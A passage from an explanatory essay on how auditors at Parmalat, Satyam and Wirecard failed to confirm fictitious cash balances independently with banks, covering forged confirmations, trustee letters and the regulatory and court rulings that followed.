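Several former Parmalat executives disputed this account. Luciano Del Soldato, who was briefly finance chief, testified that two Grant Thornton partners had advised the company to set up Bonlat, according to Storelli. Italian authorities accused Penca and another partner, Maurizio Bianchi, of helping to devise the scheme, and both men denied wrongdoing, according to Time (2004). The executives faced charges themselves and had an interest in spreading the blame, like the Equity Funding officers who testified against their auditors.

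The Italian parliament's inquiry, reported in *Sui rapporti tra il sistema delle imprese* (Pedrizzi and Pontone, 2004), found that people inside Parmalat had forged documents and that outside controls had failed. It left the courts to decide whether the people responsible for checking had been negligent or complicit.

Even on Grant Thornton's account, having been deceived is a defence only against the charge that the firm joined in the fraud. It doesn't explain why the firm relied on the March letter when the bank told the truth once someone asked it directly.

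### What the courts decided

Italian police arrested Penca and Bianchi on 31 December 2003. Cohen Milstein, an American law firm that represented the investors, lists a two-year sentence for Parmalat's outside lawyer, Gian Paolo Zini, but only arrests and accusations for the two auditors. It also lists a €149 million fine on Deloitte but doesn't name the authority that imposed it, so the payment may not have been a fine. Kaplan noted that Italian authorities had indicted Deloitte's Italian firm. Tanzi received a ten-year prison sentence.

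In the United States, the investors sued the auditors' international organisations as well as the Italian firms. In June 2005 Judge Kaplan allowed fraud claims against both organisations to go ahead, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. In January 2009 he rejected Deloitte's argument that a recent Supreme Court decision had ended this kind of liability for an agent's acts. He also cited evidence that the international organisation had dictated the methods and software its member firms used in audits.

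Parmalat's own claims were less successful. Enrico Bondi, the administrator who took over the company, sued Grant Thornton, accusing it of helping Parmalat's former executives loot the company. In September 2009 Kaplan dismissed the suit under the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, which bars a plaintiff from recovering for wrongdoing in which it took part. Bondi argued that the insiders had stolen from Parmalat and that the company had gained nothing. Kaplan answered that Parmalat had raised and spent millions of euros for corporate purposes, according to Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*. Because the ruling depended on who was suing, Kaplan did not have to decide whether the audits had been adequate.

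The parties then argued for years about which court should hear the case. The federal appeal court in New York revived it in January 2011 and in 2012 ordered its return to the Illinois state courts, where Bondi had first sued. The case first went to a federal judge in Chicago, who adopted Kaplan's findings and dismissed it in April 2013, as Accountancy Age's *Grant Thornton wins dismissal of Parmalat case* reported. On 25 June 2014 another appeal court reversed that dismissal because the Chicago judge had no authority to rule on the merits, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Parmalat Capital Finance Ltd. v. Grant Thornton International* (2014). The case then had to start again in Illinois, more than ten years after the bank's fax, and these courts had not ruled on how Grant Thornton had checked the account.

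## Satyam, 2001–2009: two sets of bank records

On 7 January 2009, B. Ramalinga Raju, the chairman of Satyam Computer Services, emailed India's markets regulator to confess that most of the company's cash did not exist. Satyam was one of the world's leading software outsourcing companies, and its shares traded in India and New York. Its books for 30 September 2008 showed ₹53.61 billion of cash and bank balances, and Raju admitted that ₹50.4 billion of this, a little over $1 billion, was fictitious.

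The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), took nine years to decide what to do about the auditors, partly because they went to court to challenge its powers and its handling of witnesses. SEBI's *Order under Sections 11(1), 11(4) and 11B*, dated 10 January 2018, describes in detail how the bank confirmations reached the auditors. It remains unclear how Parmalat's forged letter reached its auditors. Satyam's auditors had letters straight from the banks that gave the true balances of the company's deposits, as well as letters supplied by Satyam that gave false ones.

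The auditor was Price Waterhouse, a group of eleven Indian firms that shared a brand with the firm that had audited McKesson. It took on Satyam as a client in April 2000. S. Gopalakrishnan signed the audit reports until March 2007, and Srinivas Talluri signed them after that.

### From false sales to false cash

For the quarter to September 2008, Satyam reported revenue of ₹2,700 crore and an operating profit of ₹649 crore. Raju said the real figures were ₹2,112 crore and ₹61 crore. Both are ₹588 crore lower than reported, and Raju said the false cash had grown by the same amount that quarter.

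Satyam had to record false payments into a bank account to support its false sales, as Parmalat had done for its invented milk sales. SEBI's investigators listed 7,561 false invoices from 2003 onwards, worth about ₹5,118 crore, and Satyam's books showed about ₹3,983 crore received for them. Another 27 invoices, for $58 million, billed seven customers that did not exist.

Price Waterhouse disputed the list of invoices, which came largely from a Satyam finance executive who had relied on colleagues for some of the checks. The firm also pointed out that staff had entered the false invoices through a spreadsheet import, and that the same import method had produced about 67,000 invoices that nobody questioned.

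The audit team concentrated on payroll and revenue. It considered cash a relatively low risk, because Satyam appeared very profitable and similar companies held as much or more. But by September 2008, cash and bank balances made up about 70% of Satyam's total assets. The company had more than 125 bank accounts, but about a third of the money was supposedly in one current account at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda, an Indian bank, and most of the rest was supposedly in fixed deposits at five other banks.

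### The account in New York

On 30 September 2008, Satyam's books showed ₹1,782.6 crore (about $380 million) in the New York account. The bank later told SEBI that the balance had been ₹50.72 crore (about $11 million). The gap had grown from ₹494 crore at the end of June 2007 to ₹1,732 crore.

According to SEBI's investigators, Satyam received two versions of its bank statement. The daily statement, which the investigators found accurate, came by email, and accounts staff printed and filed it. The monthly statement came by internal courier from the chairman's office and had extra entries, mostly receipts. Staff used the monthly version to close the books and gave it to the auditors.

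The investigators also alleged that the auditors knew about the accurate daily statements. They said that staff had made entries from these statements and then reversed them at the end of the month to match the monthly ones, and that the auditors had seen the reversals. Price Waterhouse denied this, saying that the so-called daily statements covered a whole month and had no letterhead, whereas the monthly ones were on the bank's letterhead. If so, the forged statements looked more official than the genuine ones. SEBI concluded that the evidence did not "conclusively establish" that the auditors knew of the daily statements or the reversals, and it accepted the firm's account on this point.

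### Circular reconciliation

The auditors' main test of the New York balance was a bank reconciliation, which compares the company's ledger with the bank's record of the same account. The two balances seldom match exactly on a given day because, for example, a cheque the company has written may not have reached the bank yet. Staff list such items, adjust for them and check that the balances then match. The test is useful because the two organisations keep their records separately, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

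Satyam's staff prepared the reconciliation using the bank statement from the chairman's office. Suppose someone added a false receipt of ₹100 crore to that statement and staff copied it into the ledger. The auditor would find ₹100 crore in both records, just as if a customer had really paid. The match is about equally probable whether or not the money exists, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. By comparing the records, the auditor could still catch a clerk who typed 10 instead of 100, but not a false figure entered in both.

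Price Waterhouse said that besides comparing the two totals, its team had checked the arithmetic, traced the balances to the bank statements, and used statements for the first days of the next period to see whether outstanding items had cleared. It said the team had recorded this work every quarter in its electronic working papers, and several former staff confirmed this under cross-examination. SEBI objected that the books, reconciliations and monthly statements had all come from Satyam, and that nothing in the working papers suggested that anyone had obtained a statement directly from the bank. The statements for the first days of the next period also came from Satyam, and their entries matched those in the monthly statements.

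The team also used these statements to check the fixed deposits, by tracing the deposited money back to the statements. As at McKesson, the tests agreed because the documents behind them came from one source. A single statement sent by the bank to the auditors would have given them an independent check.

### Who wrote to the bank?

Price Waterhouse said it had also sought and received confirmations from Bank of Baroda. The firm's files held confirmations of the New York balance for 12 of the 34 quarters of Satyam's accounts that it reviewed. All 12 had come through Satyam. According to SEBI, they were photocopies of emails that the bank had supposedly sent to Satyam's representative in the United States, who passed them on to Hyderabad.

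The bank told SEBI by email that it had never received a request from Price Waterhouse. The firm objected that the email was unsworn and that it could not cross-examine the author. The objection is reasonable, since a bank branch could lose track of a letter over eight years. But the firm could have rebutted the bank's statement with a copy of one request, and it produced none, although its own manual required staff to keep a record of such correspondence.

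Siva Prasad Pulavarthi, who managed the audit until 2005, gave a different account. He testified that the team first sent the bank its usual Indian form, got no answer, and then learned to use a form approved by American bankers. But he also said that Radha Raju, a Satyam employee in New Jersey, was the contact with the bank and supplied the statements. Talluri's evidence to SEBI included letters in which Radha Raju asked the bank for confirmations and gave it a fax number for the replies. She later forwarded the confirmations to colleagues in Hyderabad. So even if the bank sent a genuine reply, at least two people at Satyam would have handled it before an auditor saw it.

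In its working papers for 2001–02, the audit team noted that it had not received the New York confirmation directly and had relied on the one Satyam had received. The papers also show that, for the quarter to December 2001, the team decided at the planning stage to send no confirmation requests. The auditors evidently knew the procedure, because they wrote directly to other banks, in India and abroad, where Satyam had little or no money.

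Talluri also submitted a handwriting expert's report. He and the firm argued that the figures and signatures on the confirmations in their files matched those on letters SEBI had obtained directly from the bank. SEBI replied that it did not need to decide whether the confirmations were forged, because the question was whether the auditors had followed the procedure that would have exposed the fraud. This reply answers a charge of carelessness well, but leaves unclear how the false confirmations were made. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph of the order, in which SEBI wrote that nobody denied the forgery.

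SEBI's investigators had said that the auditors could have checked the account through internet banking, but SEBI found no evidence that this was possible at the time.

### Fixed deposits at five banks

The fixed deposits accounted for almost two-thirds of the false cash. SEBI compared the balances in Satyam's books on 30 September 2008 with those the banks confirmed after the confession. It also listed the quarters from June 2007 to September 2008 in which each bank had replied directly to the auditors on the auditors' own form.

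| Bank | In Satyam's books (₹ crore) | Confirmed by the bank (₹ crore) | Direct replies in six quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank | 613.32 | 1.32 | 1 |
| HDFC Bank | 704.16 | nil | 1 |
| HSBC | 798.95 | nil | 5 |
| ICICI Bank | 725.30 | nil | 1 |
| BNP Paribas | 476.64 | 8.64 | 5 |
| Total | 3,318.37 | 9.96 | 13 of 30 |

Price Waterhouse described the procedure in its first reply to SEBI. Each quarter, a manager on the audit team signed a request on the firm's letterhead, addressed to the branch where Satyam had supposedly placed the deposit. Satyam then sent the request to the bank with its own covering letter.

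Equity Funding's auditors had at least posted their own letter, although the company had written a false address on the envelope. At Satyam, the company held the letter and could send it, change it or throw it away. Under AAS 30, the Indian standard then in force, auditors were to send requests themselves and ask for replies to come directly to them, much as under American rules now. Price Waterhouse had given its staff the same instruction in its manual, warning that without control of the letters there was a risk that a client "withholds confirmations which they know will reveal discrepancies, or manipulates the responses".

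Satyam did both, if SEBI's account is right. Many of the banks' direct replies never reached the auditors. Satyam instead gave them letters on what looked like bank letterhead, addressed to the auditors, that stated the deposits in a single sentence. All five banks told SEBI they had not sent these letters. Thirteen genuine replies still reached the auditors directly in those six quarters, at least one from each bank, and according to SEBI's investigators they gave the true balances.

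### How the auditors explained the two sets

SEBI's investigators accused the auditors of ignoring the accurate letters. Price Waterhouse answered that it had used both sets, because it believed the direct replies mainly covered current accounts and short-term deposits, while the letters from Satyam covered long-term deposits at other branches of the same bank.

One example was Satyam's balance at BNP Paribas in September 2008. The bank told the auditors directly that Satyam had ₹8.64 crore. A letter from Satyam listed another ₹468 crore. The auditors added the two and got ₹476.64 crore, which matched the figure in Satyam's books.

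This explanation answers the charge that the auditors threw the true letters away. It is also a plausible account of what a busy team might have thought, since a company can have accounts at several branches and the firm had sent requests to more than one. But the exact total proved very little, because anyone at Satyam who knew the true balance could subtract it from the figure in the books and put the difference in a forged letter.

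SEBI gave several reasons for rejecting the explanation:

- Price Waterhouse had never received direct letters from more than one branch of the same bank, so it had no experience to support its assumption.
- None of the letters from Satyam indicated that the figure covered only one branch.
- Those letters gave one combined total for each bank, without account or receipt numbers, although the auditors had asked for details and Satyam supposedly held more than 20 deposits at each bank.
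- One letter from ICICI Bank did not even name Satyam.

The investigators had also noticed that the letters Satyam handed over carried the addresses of the banks' registered or corporate offices, rather than those of the branches to which the auditors had addressed their requests. This makes the branch theory harder to believe, because a head office would have had to answer for one branch and leave out another.

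The pattern of replies was also suspicious. Five unrelated banks had each answered the auditors directly about small balances at least once, while their supposed replies about the large deposits came only through Satyam. An internal rule might explain this at one bank, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for it at all five. The auditors could have checked by asking BNP Paribas whether Satyam had any other deposits there.

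SEBI found no sign that the auditors had ever followed up with the banks. M.N.V. Gayatri, who worked on the audit from 2005 to 2007, testified that the team had asked Satyam's officials why other branches had not replied directly. Nobody pursued the matter, she said, and "comfort was taken from FD [fixed deposit] receipts produced by the company".

### Receipts, reputation and common practice

Those receipts were Price Waterhouse's main evidence for the deposits. A bank issues a receipt when a customer places a fixed deposit. Every quarter, the auditors inspected Satyam's receipts and compared them with its list. Price Waterhouse said that Indian professional guidance recommended this, and that the bank letters were only an additional check. It also cited the rule that lets auditors decide whether to use external confirmations.

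SEBI accepted that auditors had this discretion but said they had to consider the size of the balance and the risk of fraud when using it. For deposits that made up almost two-thirds of the company's cash, it thought only direct confirmation from the banks was sufficient. The receipts were also forged, so they were no better as evidence than the monthly statements.

The firm also argued that banks were slow to answer and that most auditors handled this the same way. It cited instructions about the problem that India's central bank issued to banks in 2011, and a review which found that in 2013 Indian audit firms still generally did not comply strictly with the standard on confirmations. SEBI agreed that banks followed no uniform format, so an odd layout did not in itself make a letter suspicious. But under AAS 30, auditors could turn to other evidence only after trying to get an answer from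 the bank.

McKesson's auditors had more success with a similar argument about common practice, because in 1938 the profession did not yet require them to write to customers. By the time of the Satyam audits, both the national standard and the firm's own manual contained the requirement. Evidence that other firms also broke the rule may show that Price Waterhouse was no worse than its competitors, but it does not make the bank letters any more reliable.

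Price Waterhouse also pointed to Satyam's reputation, including its corporate governance awards and distinguished board. According to the judgment of the Securities Appellate Tribunal (2019), which hears appeals against SEBI, a PCAOB inspection in 2006–07 found nothing adverse. The awards rested partly on financial statements the auditors had approved, so, like the analysts' studies of Parmalat, they were not independent evidence about the bank accounts. SEBI answered that an auditor bound to professional scepticism should not let reputation influence how it judges evidence.

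### The same practice at other clients

American regulators reached their conclusions sooner. On 5 April 2011, five firms in the Indian network settled with the SEC and the PCAOB for $7.5 million in total. The SEC (2011) imposed $6 million of this, its largest penalty on a foreign accounting firm at the time. The PCAOB (2011) fined two of the firms the other $1.5 million. Satyam itself paid the SEC $10 million.

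The PCAOB found that the auditors had relied on Satyam's management to send the requests to the banks and return the replies, which violated the auditors' own plan and the American standard. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. They had to accept an independent monitor and could not take on new American-listed clients for at least six months.

Both regulators also found that the problem went well beyond Satyam. According to the SEC, staff across the Indian network "routinely relinquished control of the delivery and receipt of cash confirmations" to their clients, and rarely, if ever, questioned the replies or followed up with the banks. The PCAOB found that this had gone on for many years without the network's quality control detecting it.

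Presumably most of those clients were honest, so the practice usually did no visible harm. When an honest company forwards letters from its bank, they look much the same as letters the auditors collect themselves, and the accounts are right either way. A firm could therefore go for years without learning that the check did not work.

The finding is also relevant to whether the auditors were complicit in the fraud. If Satyam had been the only client they let post the letters, that would have suggested a special arrangement. Since staff did the same for other clients, careless auditors would have been about as likely as corrupt ones to let Satyam do it. The failure to question the two sets of letters is more specific to Satyam, but a team that took its client's word for most things could have made that mistake too.

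### Negligent or complicit

In India, SEBI's power to act depended on this distinction. Price Waterhouse had argued in the Bombay High Court in 2010 that only the accountants' professional body, the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, could discipline auditors. The court let SEBI proceed but set a limit, which the Securities Appellate Tribunal later quoted as binding. SEBI could keep auditors away from listed companies if the evidence showed that they had knowingly taken part in a fraud. If they had left something out without guilty intent or connivance, SEBI could not issue directions against them.

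SEBI decided in 2018 that the auditors had been more than careless. It had little direct evidence of what they knew, and it had accepted that the daily statements did not prove knowledge. It based its inference on the number of lapses and how long they had lasted. In its order, SEBI called it "inconceivable" that professional scepticism could be missing throughout an exercise of more than eight years, as quoted in BloombergQuint's *The Undoing of Price Waterhouse in the Satyam Scam Case*.

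SEBI barred the whole Price Waterhouse network from certifying listed companies for two years, and the two partners for three. It also ordered the partners and the Bangalore firm to give up ₹13.09 crore, plus 12% annual interest from the date of Raju's confession. By the time of the order, interest had brought the total to about ₹27 crore.

Price Waterhouse replied that the order went against the High Court's directions. It said it had learned the lessons of Satyam and invested heavily in its audits, and that the American-appointed monitor had confirmed this in 2015 (Nagpur Today, 2018).

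On 9 September 2019, the tribunal lifted the ban. Thakur (2019), in *Ruling of SAT in Price Waterhouse / Satyam Case*, summarised the tribunal's reasoning for Indian accountants. SEBI may prove fraud against people who trade in securities by showing that it is more likely than not. Auditors do not trade in securities, so the tribunal required direct evidence that they had connived in the fraud and had led others to trade. It found no such evidence, and held that negligence, even when repeated, did not amount to fraud.

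The tribunal also thought the ban served no protective purpose more than ten years after the fraud, since the firms had kept auditing without complaints and had made changes that satisfied US regulators. It saw no reason to punish the whole network for the work of one firm. But it found the auditors negligent on certain counts and upheld the order to return the fees.

The part of the ruling about fees is hard to reconcile with the High Court's position that SEBI cannot issue directions for negligence alone, because it lets SEBI order negligent auditors to give up their fees.

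BloombergQuint's *PW-Satyam Case* reports that lawyers and other experts also criticised the tribunal for placing too heavy a burden of proof on SEBI. Their complaint has some force, because auditors who join a fraud seldom write it down, and direct evidence often has to come from an insider. Equity Funding's controller, for example, testified that he had forged confirmations because an auditor asked him to. At Satyam, the insider evidence favoured the auditors, at least by Price Waterhouse's account. The firm relied on a statement by the finance chief that the audit team had played no part in the fraud.

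Even so, the evidence about confirmations only weakly supported SEBI's inference. The American regulators had found that staff habitually made the same lapse with other clients, so it could have recurred for eight years without anyone deciding each year to look away. The repetition shows how poor the firm's controls were, but it is much weaker evidence of what Gopalakrishnan and Talluri knew.

A court in Hyderabad convicted the two partners, along with Raju, in April 2015, and they appealed.

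SEBI appealed the tribunal's ruling to the Supreme Court of India. On 18 November 2019, in *Securities and Exchange Board of India versus Price Waterhouse and Co*, two judges suspended the tribunal's remarks about SEBI's powers until the next hearing. Modak's *PwC-Satyam case* reported that this restored SEBI's power to restrain auditors. The judges did not restore the ban itself.

Other SEBI cases against auditors have since joined the appeal. In one of them, the court admitted the appeals for final hearing in February 2024 and later set a date of 5 February 2025, according to eCourtsIndia's *Securities And Exchange Board Of India vs. M. V. Damania And Co*. The same docket listed the Price Waterhouse appeal as still pending in March 2026, more than seventeen years after Raju's email.

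## Wirecard, 2015–2020: a trustee between the auditor and the bank

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, announced in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for almost a decade. The forgers at Parmalat and Satyam had used banks' letterheads, but for most of the Wirecard years EY had no bank letter, real or forged, to support this money. It relied on a trustee, a company in Singapore that supposedly held the money in bank accounts on Wirecard's behalf.

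The most detailed account of what EY collected is Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags*, an April 2021 report to the German parliament's inquiry committee. Martin Wambach, an auditor at the firm, led the team, which had a month to read EY's working papers on laptops in EY's Berlin office. If EY had not documented a piece of work, the team treated it as not done, so EY may have done more than its files show. The team did not judge any audit as a whole.

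### The partner business

When a shopper pays an online merchant by card, a business called an acquirer collects the money from the card network and passes it to the merchant, minus a fee. If the merchant never delivers and can't refund the shopper, the acquirer has to cover the refund, so it holds back part of the merchant's money for a while as security.

Wirecard did this work itself through a subsidiary, Wirecard Bank. It also claimed to have passed many merchants on to three partners: Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in Manila and Senjo (formerly Rising Sun) in Singapore. Some of these merchants sold pornography, gambling or dating services, and EY noted that Wirecard could lose its Visa licence if it handled too many of them. Others were in countries where Wirecard Bank had no licence.

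The merchants had contracts with the partners, not with Wirecard, and the partners paid Wirecard a commission. Wirecard relied on the partners' statements for the amount of commission it had earned, and these statements had no signatures or invoice numbers. In 2014 this business supplied half of the group's revenue and three-quarters of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, a 2021 Financial Times article published in The Irish Times, reports that Wirecard's insolvency administrator later concluded that the business had probably never existed.

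### Why the profits sat with a trustee

The partners were supposed to pay the commission after six to nine months. But Wirecard had promised to cover their losses on the merchants, and had to put up security for that promise. For services that customers paid for in advance, such as subscriptions, the security was 33% of a year's payments. When the commission fell due, the partners kept it as security.

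Suppose the advance payments through one partner grow from €300 million to €400 million a year. The security rises from €99 million to €132 million, so the partner keeps another €33 million of Wirecard's commission. As long as the business grew quickly, Wirecard could report large profits while receiving very little money.

Rödl & Partner found it hard to see why the partners needed so much protection. The partners could already draw on money held back from merchants, six to nine months of unpaid commission and cash deposits from Wirecard. EY's files recorded no losses on this business from 2011 to 2018.

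Before 2015, the unpaid commission was a debt the partners owed Wirecard. EY noted that Wirecard's managers checked that the partners had not spent the money by asking them in meetings, and kept no formal record of those meetings. In 2015 Wirecard supposedly had the money moved into trustee (or escrow) accounts controlled by Citadelle Corporate Services in Singapore. The accounts were said to be at OCBC, a large Singapore bank.

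The move made Wirecard's balance sheet look much stronger, because debts owed by little-known companies in Dubai and Manila were now recorded as cash. EY at first thought money pledged as security should not count as cash. It later accepted the treatment, reasoning that Wirecard could free the money within three months by offering the partners a bank guarantee instead. Rödl & Partner found no evidence in the files that Wirecard had such a guarantee or could have got one.

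### A trustee's answer is second-hand

The bank's own ledger is the authoritative record of an account's balance. A trustee may have the legal right to control the account, but it learns the balance from the bank, so its confirmation is secondhand. An auditor who relies on that confirmation has to trust both the trustee's honesty and the accuracy of whatever records the trustee has seen.

The hypothetical auditor who is 90% sure that some cash exists would be 99.8% sure after a direct confirmation from the bank, but only about 94.6% sure after a confirmation from a trustee. This assumes that a trustee holding the money confirms it 98% of the time, and that a trustee without the money falsely confirms it half the time, perhaps because it is part of the fraud. The figure of one half is a guess, but an auditor who knows little about the trustee has no good reason to assume the 2% rate of false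 confirmation used for a bank.

EY had reason to look into Citadelle. During the 2016 audit, EY's forensic staff found that the company secretary of a Senjo company had the same name as someone who had signed one of Citadelle's confirmations. According to Rödl & Partner, an identity number in the documents showed that they were the same person. Replies from Senjo and Citadelle might therefore not be independent. Rödl & Partner found no sign that anyone at EY had followed up the match.

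The trust contract also gave Wirecard no right to see monthly statements, bank confirmations or even proof that anyone had opened the accounts. A company that had really entrusted hundreds of millions of euros to someone else would normally want all three.

### What EY tested

A payment supposedly passed from the merchant's customers to the partner, from the partner to the trustee, and from the trustee into the bank. EY tested the parts of this chain very unevenly:

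1. **Merchants.** In 2015 EY made test purchases on merchants' websites and traced them into Al Alam's computer system. The purchases suggested that some customers were real, but not how much business they brought. The files do not show that EY wrote to any merchants.
2. **Partners.** EY asked every partner to confirm what it owed and what was in the trustee accounts. It controlled the sending and return of these requests properly, and its staff visited one partner each year.
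3. **Payments to Wirecard.** EY looked for receipts on statements from Wirecard Bank, which belonged to the group it was auditing.
4. **Trustee.** EY had the trust contracts and Citadelle's confirmations.
5. **Bank.** Critics later faulted EY for not asking OCBC for documents directly, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times carried in January 2023.

The payments recorded at Wirecard Bank were weak evidence because Wirecard owned the bank, just as Equity Funding owned Bishops Bank. On 30 December 2014 Wirecard Bank recorded a receipt of €23 million for PayEasy's account, but the payer was another company, which EY noted as "unknown". Al Alam paid mostly by cheque, about €40 million between 2015 and 2017. The cheques were drawn on Al Alam's own accounts at Wirecard Bank and printed in German, which was odd for a company in Dubai. For one cheque of about €3 million, the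 bank's slip listed Wirecard Bank as the issuer.

This table lists the replies about the partner balances. It draws on Rödl & Partner's findings and, for 2018, also on the article in The Irish Times. Neither source mentions a confirmation from OCBC for any of these years.

| Accounts for | From the partners | From the trustee |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Confirmed debts of €128.4 million, with no differences | No trustee yet |
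| 2015 | Confirmed debts and trustee balances | Letters dated 28 March 2016, not addressed to EY |
| 2016 | Confirmed debts and trustee balances | Letters not addressed to EY, and none for one account at the year end |
| 2017 | Confirmed debts and trustee balances | Confirmations obtained |
| 2018 | Confirmed balances | A letter addressed to EY, without account numbers |

From 2015 to 2017, most of the partners' figures did not match Wirecard's at first. But every difference came from the split between unpaid debts and money already with the trustee, and EY could resolve it. These small differences may have been reassuring, since they looked like the normal result of two companies keeping separate books, but they were not evidence that the bank had the money.

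EY could have bypassed the partners most directly by writing to their merchants, as Rödl & Partner suggested. In an addendum on the 2018 audit, the Rödl & Partner team also criticised EY for not adequately verifying the volume of PayEasy's most important merchant and for not reconciling the other merchants' figures. By the time of that audit, Wirecard had agreed to buy the payment systems of Al Alam and Senjo, with effect from 1 January 2018, but The Irish Times reported that EY still did not fully audit them.

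### Looking for PayEasy

EY had doubts about the partners early on. During the audit of the 2014 accounts, it asked its forensic staff to check whether the partners legally existed, were independent of Wirecard and were financially stable. Rödl & Partner noted that using forensic specialists in an ordinary audit was unusual, and took this to suggest that EY had noticed warning signs.

PayEasy owed €62.5 million at the time, about 18% of all the money owed to the group. In March 2015 a member of EY's Philippine staff went to the address Wirecard had given and learned that PayEasy had moved out. The building's managers did not know where it had gone. PayEasy's website did not work and its telephone was always busy. The Philippine company register still listed it but did not show whether it was active, and the latest document on file was from 2011.

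The investigator reported most of this on 9 March and the results from the register at 7.26 a.m. on 13 March. At 9.27 a woman who described herself as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Her explanation was that a regional office had failed to pass on the company's older records. Marsalek forwarded the email to the finance chief, Burkhard Ley, who sent it to EY at 9.58.

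EY's files contain no record of any attempt to check this explanation. It concluded "Keine Beanstandungen" (no objections) on the partners and approved the accounts in April. The investigator had gone to a building and asked strangers who had no stake in the answer. EY then settled the matter with an email it received through two members of Wirecard's management board, so the email was no more reliable than evidence from the company itself.

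Later checks turned up similar problems. A credit agency reported Al Alam's 2016 revenue as $3 million, while the figures Al Alam gave EY were in the hundreds of millions. PayEasy's 2018 accounts showed staff costs of less than €300,000 on revenue of about half a billion euros. A payments company can run with few employees, but these figures still needed an explanation. Rödl & Partner found no evidence that EY had looked into them.

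### The trustee's first reply

In February and March 2016 EY wrote to Citadelle to ask for confirmation of the whole group's trustee balances, split by company. Wirecard's accounts for 2015 showed about €150 million held with Citadelle. According to documents that the Financial Times reviewed for its article in The Irish Times, Citadelle's director, Shan Rajaratnam, replied in writing in late March that at the end of 2015 "there was no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" in Citadelle's accounts.

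EY had obtained the truth on its first attempt. On 29 March it emailed Wirecard and asked the company to "clarify the matter".

Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary and later became the main prosecution witness, told the court in Munich that the reply "caused a lot of action" inside the company. Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting, wrote to EY that the trustee had been referring only to "direct cash" and not to "trustee cash", that Citadelle had two departments for such matters, and that EY would surely receive a second confirmation. On the same day, Citadelle emailed Wirecard to confirm that it did hold the €150 million. A senior finance employee later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

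The explanation was possible but unlikely. A pedantic trustee might distinguish its own accounts from those it manages for clients, but EY had asked specifically about trustee balances, and a trustee holding €150 million would seldom deny it by mistake. Suppose a trustee with the money would deny having it once in a hundred times, and a trustee without the money would admit that half the time. The first reply should then have cut the auditor's confidence that the money existed from 90% to about 15%.

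The second reply should have done little to restore confidence, because once EY had told Wirecard about the problem, Wirecard would try to get a favourable letter whether or not the money existed. As at Satyam, the auditors received a true answer directly and a false one through the company. EY could have asked Rajaratnam for the latest statement from OCBC, or asked him to have the bank write directly to EY.

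### Letters with a movable signature

Bellenhaus testified that in later years he created false bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name. Wirecard passed them to Citadelle, which sent them to EY. EY could therefore receive a confirmation directly from the trustee, as it should, even though Wirecard had written it. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the forgery, because Citadelle was a real firm using its own address.

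Bellenhaus was on trial and had an interest in cooperating with the prosecution, but EY's files offer some support for his account. They contained two confirmations dated 2 December 2016, one for €97.5 million and one for €84 million. When Rödl & Partner opened the PDFs in the standard program on EY's computers and hovered over the signature and the company stamp, the name "Oliver", Bellenhaus's first name, appeared in both files.

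Somebody had pasted the signatures and stamps into the letters electronically. In one file, the team could drag them around the page. The pasted images were dated 15 and 16 February 2017, more than ten weeks after the date on the letters.

Plenty of honest businesses paste a scanned signature into a letter, and a first name in a file does not prove who made it. An auditor who read the letters on paper could not have seen any of this. But some of the other problems were plain to any reader:

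- A letter from March 2016 named the wrong Wirecard subsidiary as the owner of Al Alam's trustee money.
- In May 2016 Citadelle confirmed €41.5 million for Al Alam in an account that it otherwise used only for Senjo.
- The letterheads had two different email addresses, and the contact's name also varied.
- One letter, dated 12 April 2019, reached EY on 11 April.

Clerical mistakes could explain any one of these, but together they should have prompted EY to check with the bank. Rödl & Partner found no evidence that EY had pursued the inconsistencies in the 2016 letters.

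Singapore police later charged Rajaratnam with 14 counts of falsifying documents and sharing them with Wirecard and EY. They alleged that Citadelle never held such sums between 2015 and 2017.

### Twenty questions in a week

While these letters were arriving, EY was investigating other allegations against Wirecard's managers. In 2016 a partner in EY's Indian firm passed on what he had heard from the finance chief of Hermes, a group of Indian companies that Wirecard had bought. Senior Wirecard managers allegedly held secret stakes in the fund that had sold Hermes. Staff were allegedly inventing sales on von Erffa's instructions to increase the final price. The Hermes finance chief had also asked the partner what "personal compensation" he would expect for approving the sales.

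Ley promised on 8 September 2016 to disclose his personal finances but withdrew the promise four days later. EY's forensic team then spent months trying to get data from Wirecard. On 29 March 2017 EY warned the company that it would issue a qualified opinion, publicly stating a reservation about the accounts, unless EY received evidence on more than 20 open points.

A week later EY published an opinion without reservations. The forensic team had found signs of inflated profit at Hermes and had not finished investigating the other allegations. According to Rödl & Partner, EY had made up for the missing evidence mainly with spoken and written statements from the management board. Von Erffa, who was named in the allegations, was among those who signed an assurance that they had no stake in the fund.

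EY's team knew the ranking of evidence. Its planning slides from December 2016 included the ranking and an instruction to back up management's statements with other evidence. Time pressure may explain part of the lapse, since much of the evidence arrived just before the deadline. But Wirecard was responsible for many of the delays, and it benefited from them because EY received less evidence and had less time to object.

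### The Philippine certificates

In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents that cast doubt on the partner business. Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the managers, hired KPMG, a competitor of EY, for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed.

By then the money had supposedly moved from Singapore to two of the largest banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). On 20 February 2020 Wirecard's management board approved a change of trustee, from Citadelle to a lawyer in Manila. Rödl & Partner listed a BDO confirmation dated 16 March and a BPI confirmation dated 17 March, both addressed to EY, among the papers that EY's files very probably contained. Both gave balances for 31 December 2019, seven weeks before the board approved the new trustee.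 The board may have been approving a change that had already happened, but the late approval left it unclear who had controlled the money at the end of the year.

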